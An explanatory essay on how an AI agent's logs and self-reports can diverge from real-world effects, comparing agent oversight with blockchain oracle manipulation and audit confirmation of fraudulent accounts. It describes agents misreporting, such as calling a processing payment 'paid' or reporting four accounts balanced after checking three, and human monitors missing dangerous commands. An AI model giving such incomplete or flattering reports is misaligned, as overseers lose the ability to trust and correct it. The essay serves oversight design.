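# The gap between what an AI agent's logs show and what its actions do in the world

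## The records an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a command line, a web browser, email or a payment service. It works in a loop in which the model writes a request to a tool, and the software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes loops that range from a handful of requests to thousands of steps, sometimes with other agents working under the main one.

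People who use agents seldom watch all of this happen. They read about it, usually afterwards, in records that the agent and its software produce. A monitor is a person or program that reads those records and judges whether the agent's conduct is acceptable. Monitoring is mainly about effects, which are the changes that actions cause outside the record, in a computer system, an organisation or people's lives. Examples include deleting a file, sending a customer an email or moving money. Records can fail to match effects at several points, and a payment can illustrate them all.

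### Paying an invoice

Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber merchant £4,800. Someone in accounts forwards the invoice to an AI agent and asks it to pay. The agent has access to email, the company's ledger and a payment service. There are seven stages between that request and the money reaching the merchant's bank account, and the records of those stages don't all come from the same source.

The employee writes a one-line request and attaches a PDF. The software stores the request word for word, so the record of what the employee asked for is usually accurate, but it is little help in judging whether they should have asked. The invoice may be a duplicate, the employee may lack the authority to approve £4,800, or the PDF may come from a criminal who has broken into the merchant's email and changed the bank details. This last fraud is a form of business email compromise, a category in which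 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted $3 billion of losses in 2025.

Next the agent writes a plan, in prose or as a task list: read the invoice, match it to the purchase order, look up the merchant in the ledger, pay, and mark the invoice as settled. The plan records what the agent intends to do, but the agent doesn't have to carry out every item. If it skips the purchase order check, the plan still lists it.

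While it works, the model may also produce stated reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text it writes before acting. Here, it might note that the bank details on the invoice differ from those in the ledger, then conclude that the invoice is newer and therefore right. This text would be useful to any monitor, but the agent writes it, it may leave out what actually determined the choice, and the software may not keep it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and the median entry was 40 characters long.

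The next record is the tool call, a single request by the agent to a tool, with arguments such as the amount to pay (£4,800), the sort code, the account number and the payment reference. The agent chooses the arguments, and the program that runs the agent (called a scaffold or harness) writes the log entry recording that the call took place. The entry can be accurate even when the payment is wrong, because the account number may belong to a thief. It can also omit important details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits both the query and the data returned. The equivalent here would be an entry showing that the agent used the payment service at 14:02 but not who received the money.

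The payment service writes the tool result, its answer to the call, and the scaffold records it. The result can be accurate about the payment's status at 14:02 without proving that the recipient has been paid, because the payment may not have finished. Stripe's *Manage payouts*, the guide to one such service, explains that a new payment starts as "processing" and that Stripe may hold it for review, typically for up to two business days, before any money goes out. The status "posted" means that the funds have left the payer's account, but it does not guarantee that the recipient has them. Stripe's *The Payout object*, in another part of the company's documentation, notes that some payouts first show as "paid" and then change to "failed".

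The agent now tells the employee that it has paid the timber merchant's invoice for £4,800. This message is the self-report, which is the agent's own account of what it did and usually its last message to the user. The agent has replaced "processing" with "paid" and left out the changed bank details. Such omissions are normal. The self-reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied referred to about one action in eleven.

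Last, the money arrives in the right account or it doesn't, and the agent's software may never record which. The evidence is in the furniture maker's bank statement, the merchant's bank account and, if the payment went wrong, perhaps a complaint by phone weeks later. The bank statement shows that £4,800 left and perhaps where it went, but not where it should have gone. The agent may finish its work in two minutes, whereas failed payouts typically come back after two or three business days, according to Stripe, and sometimes later. Most returns happen because the destination details were wrong, for instance because the account had closed. If the money goes to a thief's open account with a plausible name, it may not be returned at all, and Stripe doesn't offer reversals for domestic payouts in the UK.

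The log consists of the agent's tool calls and their results, recorded by the software that runs the agent rather than by the agent itself. The transcript is the log plus the prompts, the agent's messages and any visible reasoning. Researchers use "log" more loosely. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, counts the model's own messages as part of the log. The narrower sense is more useful for oversight because it separates the record kept about the agent from the ones the agent writes.

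### Three gaps

Talk of a mismatch between "what the agent's records show" and "what really happened" tends to run three different mismatches together.

An agent's report may not match its log. For example, the agent might write that it matched an invoice to a purchase order when the log contains no call that opened the purchase order. The transcript contains both the report and the log, so a monitor who has it can find the mismatch by comparing them, by hand or with a program, without any other evidence. The agent's last message alone is not enough to find it.

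A gap between log and system state is harder to detect because the system state lies outside the transcript. System state is what the computers involved actually hold, such as the balance, the ledger entry and the list of payments. The log may contain a posted payment that a bank has since returned. It can also record a failure when the payment went through. If the payment service accepts the call but its reply is lost, the log contains a timeout and the agent tries again. Unless the service recognises the repeat, the merchant is paid twice, receiving £9,600 in total, while the log contains one failure and one success.

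People who test agents already check more than the transcript for this reason. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from what it calls the outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The same guide mentions WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a browser, in which the grader checks that the agent placed an order, not just that a confirmation page appeared. This check is easy for testers because they own the database. It is harder for the furniture maker, who doesn't own the merchant's bank.

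Even if a monitor has perfect knowledge of the system state, there is still a gap between that state and harm. The state shows that £4,800 left one account and sits in another, but whether the payment hurt anyone depends on whose account that is, whether the timber arrived, and whether the employee was entitled to spend the money. Hidden context is any fact that helps determine whether an action is harmful but is missing from the record. Better logging could have captured some of it. Wang and colleagues found that existing logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and running details such as timings, but less consistently keep the permissions under which an agent acted. Nian and colleagues point out that if a company requires prior approval for payments and its log has no field for approvals, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log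 contains. Better logging would not settle whether the timber arrived, because someone would have to check the yard in Leeds.

This is partly the gap between log and state again, because how much counts as "state" depends on how many systems a monitor can query. The bank has a record of who holds the account, and the approval is probably in somebody's inbox. But a complete list of account holders would not settle who was owed the money. That depends on a contract and on what people agreed to, and the databases may hold only a partial or mistaken version of those terms.

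Each gap can also occur without the others. An agent can falsely report that it checked the purchase order and then pay a valid invoice, in which case the report is wrong but nobody is harmed. It can also send money to a thief while reporting every step accurately and keeping a log that matches the bank's records.

### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

Each of these gaps can leave a monitor without a fact it needs. A monitor can also overlook a fact it has, but that is a separate problem and needs a different solution.

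If the software discarded the sentence in the agent's reasoning about the changed bank details and kept no other trace of the discrepancy, the evidence is missing. If the sentence was on the employee's screen, just above a button marked "approve", and the employee pressed the button, the employee overlooked evidence that was there. A workable test is whether a careful reader with unlimited time and nothing but the record would have caught the problem. If so, more logging won't help, and the remedy is closer attention or a program that does the reading. If not, the monitor needs another source.

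People often overlook evidence that is in front of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for permission as it worked, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one of these prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. But the text of the prompt showed the danger, so the testers who missed it did not lack the evidence.

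The same work also ran into missing evidence. A command may not show whether the code is being uploaded somewhere public or private, and that can determine whether the upload is routine or a leak. Anthropic now has the automated check look up facts like this.

### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

Checking by hand was at least conceivable while a person approved each action, but that arrangement is being phased out. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. It says one advantage is that users can leave an agent running for hours on a large task.

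Agents can also produce more work in a day than anyone could watch as it happens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that, among the company's own staff, daily users at the 99th percentile were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June, across several agents running in parallel. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August.

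Agents also increasingly act on systems that their operators do not own. The invoice in Leeds is invented, but it is close to a real case. *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the card network Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which AI agents start and complete business invoice payments without a human authenticating them. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how the agents use supplier portals to pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. Software on the buyer's side can log what the agent submitted and what the portal sent back, but the record of whether the invoice is settled is in the supplier's books.

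The owner of the outside system does not necessarily have a better record of what happened. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs, from the outside, an episode in which agents coordinated in an unintended way on a third party's wiki. The available log showed a very large number of requests but did not reliably link the wiki's responses to particular agents. The paper concludes that request records are insufficient without stable agent identities, the content of the responses and evidence of delivery.

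## The oracle problem in blockchains

A log can be complete and unaltered and still contain a wrong reply from a payment service. Blockchain developers ran into this problem years before AI agents could pay invoices, and they have studied it closely because it has cost them money.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep jointly, with no central owner whose copy counts as the real one. Each node checks every new transaction against its own copy. If Alice tries to send ten coins but the ledger shows she has only six, every node can detect this and reject the transaction. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that move money when certain conditions hold. To check these, each node runs the program on the same inputs and must get the same result.

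A smart contract can't simply look something up. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that outside calls return different results at different times, and the nodes can only agree on computations they can all repeat. Suppose a contract pays out if a token is trading above $1 at noon, and every node checks the price on an exchange's website. One node checks a second after noon, reads $1.01 and pays. Another checks two seconds later, reads $0.99 and doesn't. A third joins the network next year, re-runs the old transactions to build its copy of the ledger, and finds that the website is gone. The nodes can't agree on one ledger. A shipment's arrival in Rotterdam or the winner of an election raises the same problem.

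To get around this, somebody writes the token's price into a transaction. All the nodes then read the same figure, $1.01, and agree on what follows from it. They can verify who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the token was trading at $1.01.

An oracle brings facts about the outside world into a closed system. The oracle problem is that such a system can verify its own records but not whether the oracle's information is true. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) distinguishes the oracle from the source of the data. For example, an exchange produces a price, and the oracle fetches it and passes it on. Blockchains exist so that their users don't have to trust anyone in particular, which conflicts with the simplest solution, choosing a supplier everybody trusts. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (2023), a bulletin from the Bank for International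 Settlements, presents this as a trade-off. A more centralised oracle may be more efficient, but it puts trusted parties back into the system, while full decentralisation requires complicated protocols that slow the blockchain down.

"Oracle" has two other meanings in related fields. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In software testing, a test oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, such as a list of expected answers.

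### Borrowing against an inflated price

Lending is the simplest example of how someone can profit from bad data. A lending contract accepts one kind of token as collateral and lends out another, often one with a steady value. If the contract lends up to half the collateral's value, a borrower who deposits one million tokens trading at $1 can borrow $500,000. If the borrower never repays, the lender sells the tokens and should recover more than it lent.

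Now suppose hardly anyone trades the token. The borrower buys enough of it to push the price to $5 for a few minutes, and the oracle passes on the new price. The contract values the same million tokens at $5 million and allows a loan of $2.5 million. Nobody could have sold a million tokens at $5, because the borrower was almost the only person paying that price. The borrower keeps the money and does not repay the loan. When the price returns to $1, the lender holds tokens worth at most $1 million and is at least $1.5 million short.

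Whether this is profitable depends on what the push costs. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) defines the cost as the smallest loss an attacker must accept to move the oracle's figure by a given factor, with the loss valued at the token's proper price. An AMM, or automated market maker, is a pool of two assets in which a formula sets the price. In a common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same through every trade (ignoring fees), and the price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens.

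To raise the price fivefold in a pool of 100,000 tokens and $100,000, the attacker pays in about $123,600 and takes out about 55,300 tokens. Those tokens are really worth about $55,300, so the attacker loses about $68,300. If a pool holds D dollars' worth of each asset and the price moves by a factor r, the loss is D(√r + 1/√r − 2), which is proportional to the pool's size. Since the loan brings in $1.5 million more than the collateral is worth, the attack stays profitable until the pool holds about $2.2 million of each asset.

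The cost can be even lower than this, because an attacker who sells the tokens back to the pool before anyone else trades loses only the fees. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, or DeFi (financial services built from smart contracts), puts the cost of moving such a pool's momentary price at near zero and concludes that nobody should use that price as an oracle.

### False reports and manipulated facts

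The oracle in this example worked correctly, since the token was trading at $5 when the oracle reported $5. An oracle operator who enters $5 when the market price is $1 causes the same loss, but through a false report. False reports are not always deliberate. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) points out that bugs and poor programming in good faith also produce bad data.

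The two cases need different remedies. A second source, or a price signed by the exchange, would expose the operator but not the borrower, because every honest source would also give $5. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) allows for this kind of failure, in which an application's oracle is trustworthy and well programmed but the data was wrong at the source.

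Physical measurements can be manipulated too. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers landowners paid for carbon stored in their soil. The buyer relies on sensors, but moisture affects their readings, so a landowner can distort them by drying the site before the measurement. The sensors work correctly and the oracle relays their readings accurately, but the buyer pays for carbon that isn't there.

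### bZx and Mango Markets

Attackers hit bZx, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, twice in four days in February 2020. Both attacks used a flash loan, which lets someone borrow a large sum without collateral as long as they repay it within the same transaction. If they can't repay, Ethereum cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks little. In the second attack, the attacker used borrowed ether, Ethereum's currency, to buy a token called sUSD that was meant to be worth a dollar. The purchases more than doubled its price on the markets that bZx's oracle used. The attacker pledged sUSD at the inflated price, borrowed more ether than the sUSD was worth, repaid the flash loan and kept a little over $600,000. Nobody else could trade against the false price, because it all happened inside one transaction. The first attack, which made about $350,000, also pushed a price in a thin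 market, but it depended on a safety check in bZx's code failing to run, so it is less clearly an oracle failure.

In 2022, DeFi services lost over $400 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Mango Markets, an exchange on the Solana blockchain whose users could borrow against the value of their trading positions, lost more than a quarter of that amount in a single evening.

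Mango's oracle averaged the prices of MNGO, the exchange's own token, on three outside exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the US, later sued the trader Avraham Eisenberg. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) describes what he allegedly did on 11 October 2022. He had opened two anonymous accounts with $5 million in each. He used one to bet about $19 million, partly borrowed, that MNGO would rise, and the other to take the opposite side. He then bought MNGO on all three exchanges within half an hour. On one of them, the price rose from $0.04 to $0.45 as he bought about $75,000 worth. The price reached $0.13 and $0.91 on the other two.

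Mango's price for MNGO went from about $0.04 to $0.54. The bet on a rise was now worth more than $200 million on paper, while the losing account could lose no more than its $5 million deposit. Eisenberg used the gain as collateral to borrow $114 million, nearly everything Mango had to lend, and moved the money elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* puts the total at about $116 million. MNGO fell to about $0.02.

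A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge's reasoning on wire fraud matches the distinction between a false report and a manipulated fact. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his finding that the platform measured the collateral's actual value automatically, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". Prosecutors appealed. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide set out what borrowers had to maintain until they repaid. Eisenberg has called the trades a "successful and legal trading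 strategy".

### What the defences assume

Mango's use of three exchanges was a defence. Reading several sources protects against one of them failing or reporting falsely, provided that an attacker can't influence the others. The sources must also be separate, because five websites that copy their price from one exchange are effectively one source.

The median, or middle value, is usually harder to manipulate than the mean. If five sources give $1, $1, $1, $5 and $5, the mean is $2.60 but the median is still $1. *From Means to Medians* (2025), a study of which formula best resists manipulation, notes that popular oracles such as MakerDAO and Tellor use the median. The median stops working once an attacker moves the prices at more than half of the sources. It would also have done little for Mango, because the median of $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 is $0.45, which is close to their mean of about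 $0.50 and more than ten times the price that morning.

An oracle can also average the price over time. If an attacker holds a $1 token at $5 for one minute of a thirty-minute window, the average rises only to about $1.13. To bring the average near $5, they have to keep the price up for most of the window, buying from everyone who arrives to sell at five times the proper price. The defence therefore depends on such sellers arriving quickly, and it is weaker in a thin market like MNGO's. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra with working out how far the protection depends on market depth.

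*Ormer* (2024), a design for a pricing oracle, assumes an upper limit on how many prices in the window an attacker can manipulate. Without such a limit the task may be impossible, since a contract that receives only manipulated prices has no data from which to recover the real one. Time-averaging also makes the oracle's price lag behind real changes. If a token really does fall from $1 to $0.20, a thirty-minute average takes half an hour to catch up, and until then the lender overvalues the token as collateral.

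None of these methods suits a question like who won an election, so some oracles require people to stake money on their answers to such questions. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, uses a system called UMA. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it stands. On Polymarket, a first challenge can reset the question and start a new request for an answer, and a further challenge can send it to a vote by holders of UMA's token. A proposer whose answer loses forfeits the deposit.

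Most proposed answers are never disputed. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about one per hundred. That rate is consistent with proposers nearly always being honest, but also roughly with nobody bothering to check small markets. The deposit deters false answers only if somebody is watching, knows the right answer, can raise the money to challenge before the period runs out, and thinks a challenge is worth the trouble. A $1,000 deposit would do little to deter a person with $1 million riding on the outcome unless they expected a challenge.

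*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* builds on a related idea, peer prediction, which scores each reporter by how well their report predicts somebody else's. This can make honesty a stable strategy even if nobody ever learns the truth. Peer prediction alone does not solve the problem of the dried-out field, because all the sensors agree. The paper therefore proposes using types of sensor that respond to moisture by different amounts, so that dry soil and real carbon leave different patterns across the readings. If every sensor responds equally, the two cases look identical in the data, however many sensors there are. The method also requires knowing how each type responds, and the condition in the paper covers one kind of manipulation at a time.

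### Voting on a suit

A token vote also assumes that the question has a right answer and that the voters who control most of the tokens gain more from answering honestly than dishonestly. In 2025, both assumptions came into doubt over a Polymarket question about whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. In late June he appeared in a suit jacket, a collared shirt and suit trousers, but UMA's voters settled the question as "no".

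According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, $242 million had traded on the question, while all of UMA's tokens together were worth $95 million. The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout, and critics worried that large holders could vote for whichever side they had bet on. Comparing these sums somewhat overstates the danger, because trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. The figures aren't evidence that anyone bought the result, but they leave it unclear whether corrupting the vote would have cost more than it could earn.

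The ambiguity of the question was a deeper problem. The Defiant reported that the BBC and Reuters had called the outfit a suit, and that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. One member of the UMA community, quoted by DL News, told other users that under the rules the answer depended on whether the media believed it was a suit, not whether the voters did. Everyone involved could look at the photographs, but they disagreed about what the word "suit" covered and whose opinion counted. Clearer photographs or a more honest oracle would not have settled either point.

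Polymarket had the same difficulty with a fact about itself. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether the company would launch its US platform by the end of the year. In November, Polymarket opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that counted as going "live", and the question went to a vote.

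### How far the comparison with AI oversight goes

A monitor who accepts tool results without checking them is in much the same position as a blockchain node. Hash-chained logs make later changes detectable, so they can help the monitor confirm that nobody has edited the payment service's answer since it arrived, but not that the answer was true.

Both kinds of failure can also occur in an agent's logs. If the payment service returns "posted" for a payment it has dropped, the report is false. If a thief has changed the bank details on the invoice, the tool that opens the PDF accurately reports manipulated details. As with the soil sensors, a second program that reads the same PDF can't show whether the change was genuine, but a call to the merchant on a number from an old order would.

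A monitor can check outside sources directly, which a smart contract can't do because every node has to be able to repeat the contract's computation. The furniture maker can ring the merchant, much as auditors write directly to a client's bank, and can hold a large payment for a day while waiting for the answer. How much a monitor can check often depends on its access and on the time and money available.

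The comparison fails when the agent chooses which facts enter the record. Mango's software fixed in advance which three exchanges the oracle would read and how it would combine their prices, so Eisenberg had to move the market. But an agent writes its own queries. Suppose the furniture maker asks it to confirm that four supplier accounts balance. It can open the three that do, skip the fourth and report that all four balance, and every tool result in the log will be true. For Mango, the equivalent would be a borrower who picked which exchange the lender consulted, and when. Medians and time averages don't help, because they only combine the readings the agent chose to collect.

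The operator can take some of these choices away from the agent. The payment software could fetch the merchant's bank details from the ledger before every payment, whether or not the agent asks for them. This would work something like an oracle feed for that one fact. But this approach only covers facts the operator thought of, and an agent is useful largely because nobody has to list every step beforehand.

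Forfeited deposits don't carry over well to AI agents either. They deter false reports because the reporter could lose money, and an AI agent ordinarily has none of its own. A contract could make the agent's developer or operator pay for false reports. That would give the company a reason to build or choose a more reliable agent, but it would not directly penalise the agent for a false report in the middle of a task.

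The comparison also fails where there is no agreed number to report. MNGO had a market price of around $0.04 before the purchases, and anyone could see afterwards that $0.54 was far out of line. Much of what a monitor needs to know is more like the suit. If an employee forwards an invoice with the words "can you sort this", five honest managers might split three to two on whether the employee has authorised a payment of £4,800. A majority vote would give the company a decision, which it may well need, but the two outvoted managers would not have misread any fact.

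Tighter rules written in advance, such as "No payment above £1,000 without a manager's recorded approval", can let people answer some of these questions from a record. Polymarket's question writers try to do this too, and they often find that they have left something out. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications from question creators, most of them issued after the request for an answer was on the blockchain but before anyone had proposed one.

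## False records in accounting and how auditors test them

A company's managers write its accounts, and the investors and lenders who use them can't check the company's goods or bank balance themselves. They rely on an auditor, an outside accountant who examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Sometimes the managers want the accounts to be wrong, and they have all year to prepare for the auditor's visit.

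Suppose the furniture maker's bookkeeper invents a sale of twenty tables to a hotel for £10,000. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, so the bookkeeper adds £10,000 to sales and £10,000 to the money that customers owe. The books balance as they would after a real sale. The bookkeeper then writes an order, an invoice and a delivery note for tables that the hotel never received. An auditor who compares the ledger with the invoice, and the invoice with the delivery note, finds the records complete and consistent, because one person wrote them all to match.

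### McKesson & Robbins

McKesson & Robbins was an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted fraudster. Three of his brothers helped him under false names, two from inside the company and one from outside. The fraud came to light in December 1938. According to findings reprinted by the SEC (1968), the company's 1937 accounts showed more than $87 million of assets, of which about $19 million did not exist.

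McKesson's fictitious business was a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept them in their own warehouses. An agency called W.W. Smith & Company sold the drugs to customers abroad, and a Montreal bank called Manning & Company collected the customers' money and paid the suppliers. The suppliers, the agency and the bank were all inventions or fronts. Because the bank supposedly spent the money on more drugs, the accounts had to include very little false cash. The fictitious assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million of debts owed by customers and only $75,000 in the bank.

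The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for Coster's businesses for 14 years and spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. According to a summary that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members, the auditors had examined invoices, shipping notices, stock records and monthly statements from Manning. They had also received letters, mailed to their own offices, in which the five suppliers confirmed how much stock they were holding. All of these papers now appeared to be false or forged.

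Until 1935 the drugs were supposedly in McKesson's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, but the auditors checked the stock sheets instead of the stock. They suggested writing to the customers, but Coster asked them not to, and they didn't. The customers were real foreign firms that had done no such business with McKesson, so letters to them would probably have exposed the fraud, whereas letters to the suppliers could only have reached the conspirators.

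Price Waterhouse argued that no practical system could stop a president who conspired with people inside and outside the company, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of looking. It implied that only a check of every transaction would have caught Coster. The SEC replied that such a check would "merely have covered a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious documents". It faulted the auditors for a lack of vigilance and wanted auditors to look for evidence beyond the company's own papers more often.

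### Counting stock and writing to customers

The profession had already begun to change its rules. The first bulletin in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), issued in October 1939, made two optional steps normal practice. The auditor was now expected to attend the stock count, whenever practicable and reasonable, if stock was a significant part of the accounts, and to write directly to customers if their debts were significant.

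At an inventory count, an auditor typically picks some items from the company's list and looks for them on the shelves, which exposes invented stock. The auditor also picks items from the shelves and looks for them on the list, which exposes stock that the company has left out.

The bulletin warned that auditors are not experts in materials, so an auditor may count 400 drums without being able to tell whether they contain the right drug. Counting them also doesn't establish who owns them. For stock in outside warehouses, the bulletin accepted a written confirmation from the warehouse, but it required further inquiries if the amount was a significant share of the company's assets. A letter alone could be inadequate, as McKesson's Canadian suppliers show.

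### Parmalat's bank letter

The 2002 accounts of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, included €3.95 billion of cash and securities, supposedly held at Bank of America in New York in the name of Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. Neither the account nor the assets existed, according to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*. Bonlat's auditors, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, had certified its accounts on the basis of a forged bank confirmation, which Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* dates to 6 March 2003. The forger apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo, according to Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*, which cited an Italian newspaper.

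The letter misled two audit firms. Deloitte audited the whole group but relied extensively on Grant Thornton for the offshore companies, as Storelli explains in *Corporate Governance Failures*.

Some outsiders had noticed oddities in the accounts. Ferrarini and Giudici, who studied the collapse, quote a Merrill Lynch analyst who asked in December 2002 why Parmalat kept borrowing when its cash pile kept rising. The group appeared to be paying more on its debts than it earned on its cash. This was suspicious but didn't prove that the account was empty. Other analysts defended the strategy, in one case as a way to save tax.

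In December 2003, after Parmalat said it couldn't repay a bond, the Italian market regulator pressed Grant Thornton to ask Bank of America about the account. The bank answered with a three-line fax. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December, but Parmalat said at the time that the bank had replied on 17 December, according to the Taipei Times (2003). Parmalat disclosed the forgery on 19 December and was insolvent by the 27th. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* puts Parmalat's true debt that September at €14.3 billion or more, against the €6.4 billion it had reported.

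The audit had failed at the point where Grant Thornton accepted a letter that did not come from the bank.

### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. A trustee was supposedly holding the money for the company in escrow accounts in Asia. Wirecard said it used such accounts to settle balances with partners that processed payments in countries where it had no licence.

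One trustee was a Singapore firm called Citadelle. Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard manager, told judges in Munich that he had created bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). He said the documents then went to Citadelle, which sent them to Wirecard's auditor, EY. Singapore's OCBC Bank, where the money was supposed to be, later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

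In 2019 Wirecard said the balances had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements for the new accounts. In June 2020 the two banks named in the documents said they had no dealings with Wirecard. The Macau Daily Times reported that one bank called its document "spurious" and the other said its officers' signatures were forged. A Philippine official told Wright, in *Wirecard*, that none of the missing money had entered the country's financial system.

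Wirecard had by then also hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate allegations against it. KPMG said it could not confirm that the money existed. It had also received false papers. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). He denied any part in the wider fraud.

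If Bellenhaus's account is right, EY's check on the Singapore money failed because it relied on letters from the trustee. The trustee was outside Wirecard, but it was not the bank that supposedly held the cash.

### The current standards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the US. Its current rules on confirmation, *AS 2310* (2023), apply to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

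Under AS 2310, the auditor, not the company, chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply. If a bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank to resend the reply to the auditor. An oral answer alone doesn't count as a response. Warning signs include an unexpected return address, a missing signature and a missing copy of the original request. If an electronic service carries the messages, the auditor must examine its protections against tampering and can't use the service if the company can override them.

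A confirmation request can state the balance and ask the bank whether it is right, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. The blank form may produce better evidence, because the bank can't just agree with the company's figure, but fewer people may reply. A negative confirmation asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The PCAOB does not accept negative confirmations as sufficient evidence on their own. Silence may mean that nobody opened the letter, just as an unchallenged answer on Polymarket may mean that nobody checked it.

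For cash and customers' debts, the auditor must either obtain confirmation or look directly at information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. For customers' debts, the standard allows an exception if experience with the company or similar ones suggests that neither approach is feasible. The auditor may then use outside documents that the company has handled, such as records of later payments, a carrier's shipping papers or signed contracts. The standard makes no such exception for cash. If a bank doesn't answer a confirmation request, the auditor needs other evidence, for which the standard gives the example of viewing the account on the bank's own secure website. If the risk of misstatement is significant and the auditor has neither confirmed the item nor accessed an outside source directly, the auditor must tell the company's audit committee.

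The international counterpart is ISA 505, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. National bodies publish their own editions, such as the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021) in Australia, which conforms to it. ISA 505 also requires the auditor to control the requests and investigate any reply that contradicts the company's books. It governs how auditors confirm cash or debts once they have decided to, but doesn't itself require them to do so.

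ISA 505 also covers cases like Coster's request that the auditors not write to his customers. If managers refuse to let an auditor contact someone, the auditor has to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, and perform other checks. If the auditor concludes that the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor has to report it to the people who oversee the managers.

When a confirmation request gets no reply, ISA 505 generally lets the auditor use other evidence. The exceptions include cases where only the outside party has the information, or where signs of fraud make the company's own papers unreliable. If the auditor needs a reply in such a case and can't get one, the audit opinion may have to reflect that. Ireland has gone further than ISA 505 by prohibiting negative confirmations, according to CPA Ireland's *IAASA issue revised ISA (Ireland) 505*.

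### How much an outside letter adds

The invented tables show why auditors take this trouble. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the sale to the hotel is false. A real sale would have an invoice, and a competent fraudster would have forged one, so finding an invoice leaves the chance at 10%. The order and the delivery note don't change it either.

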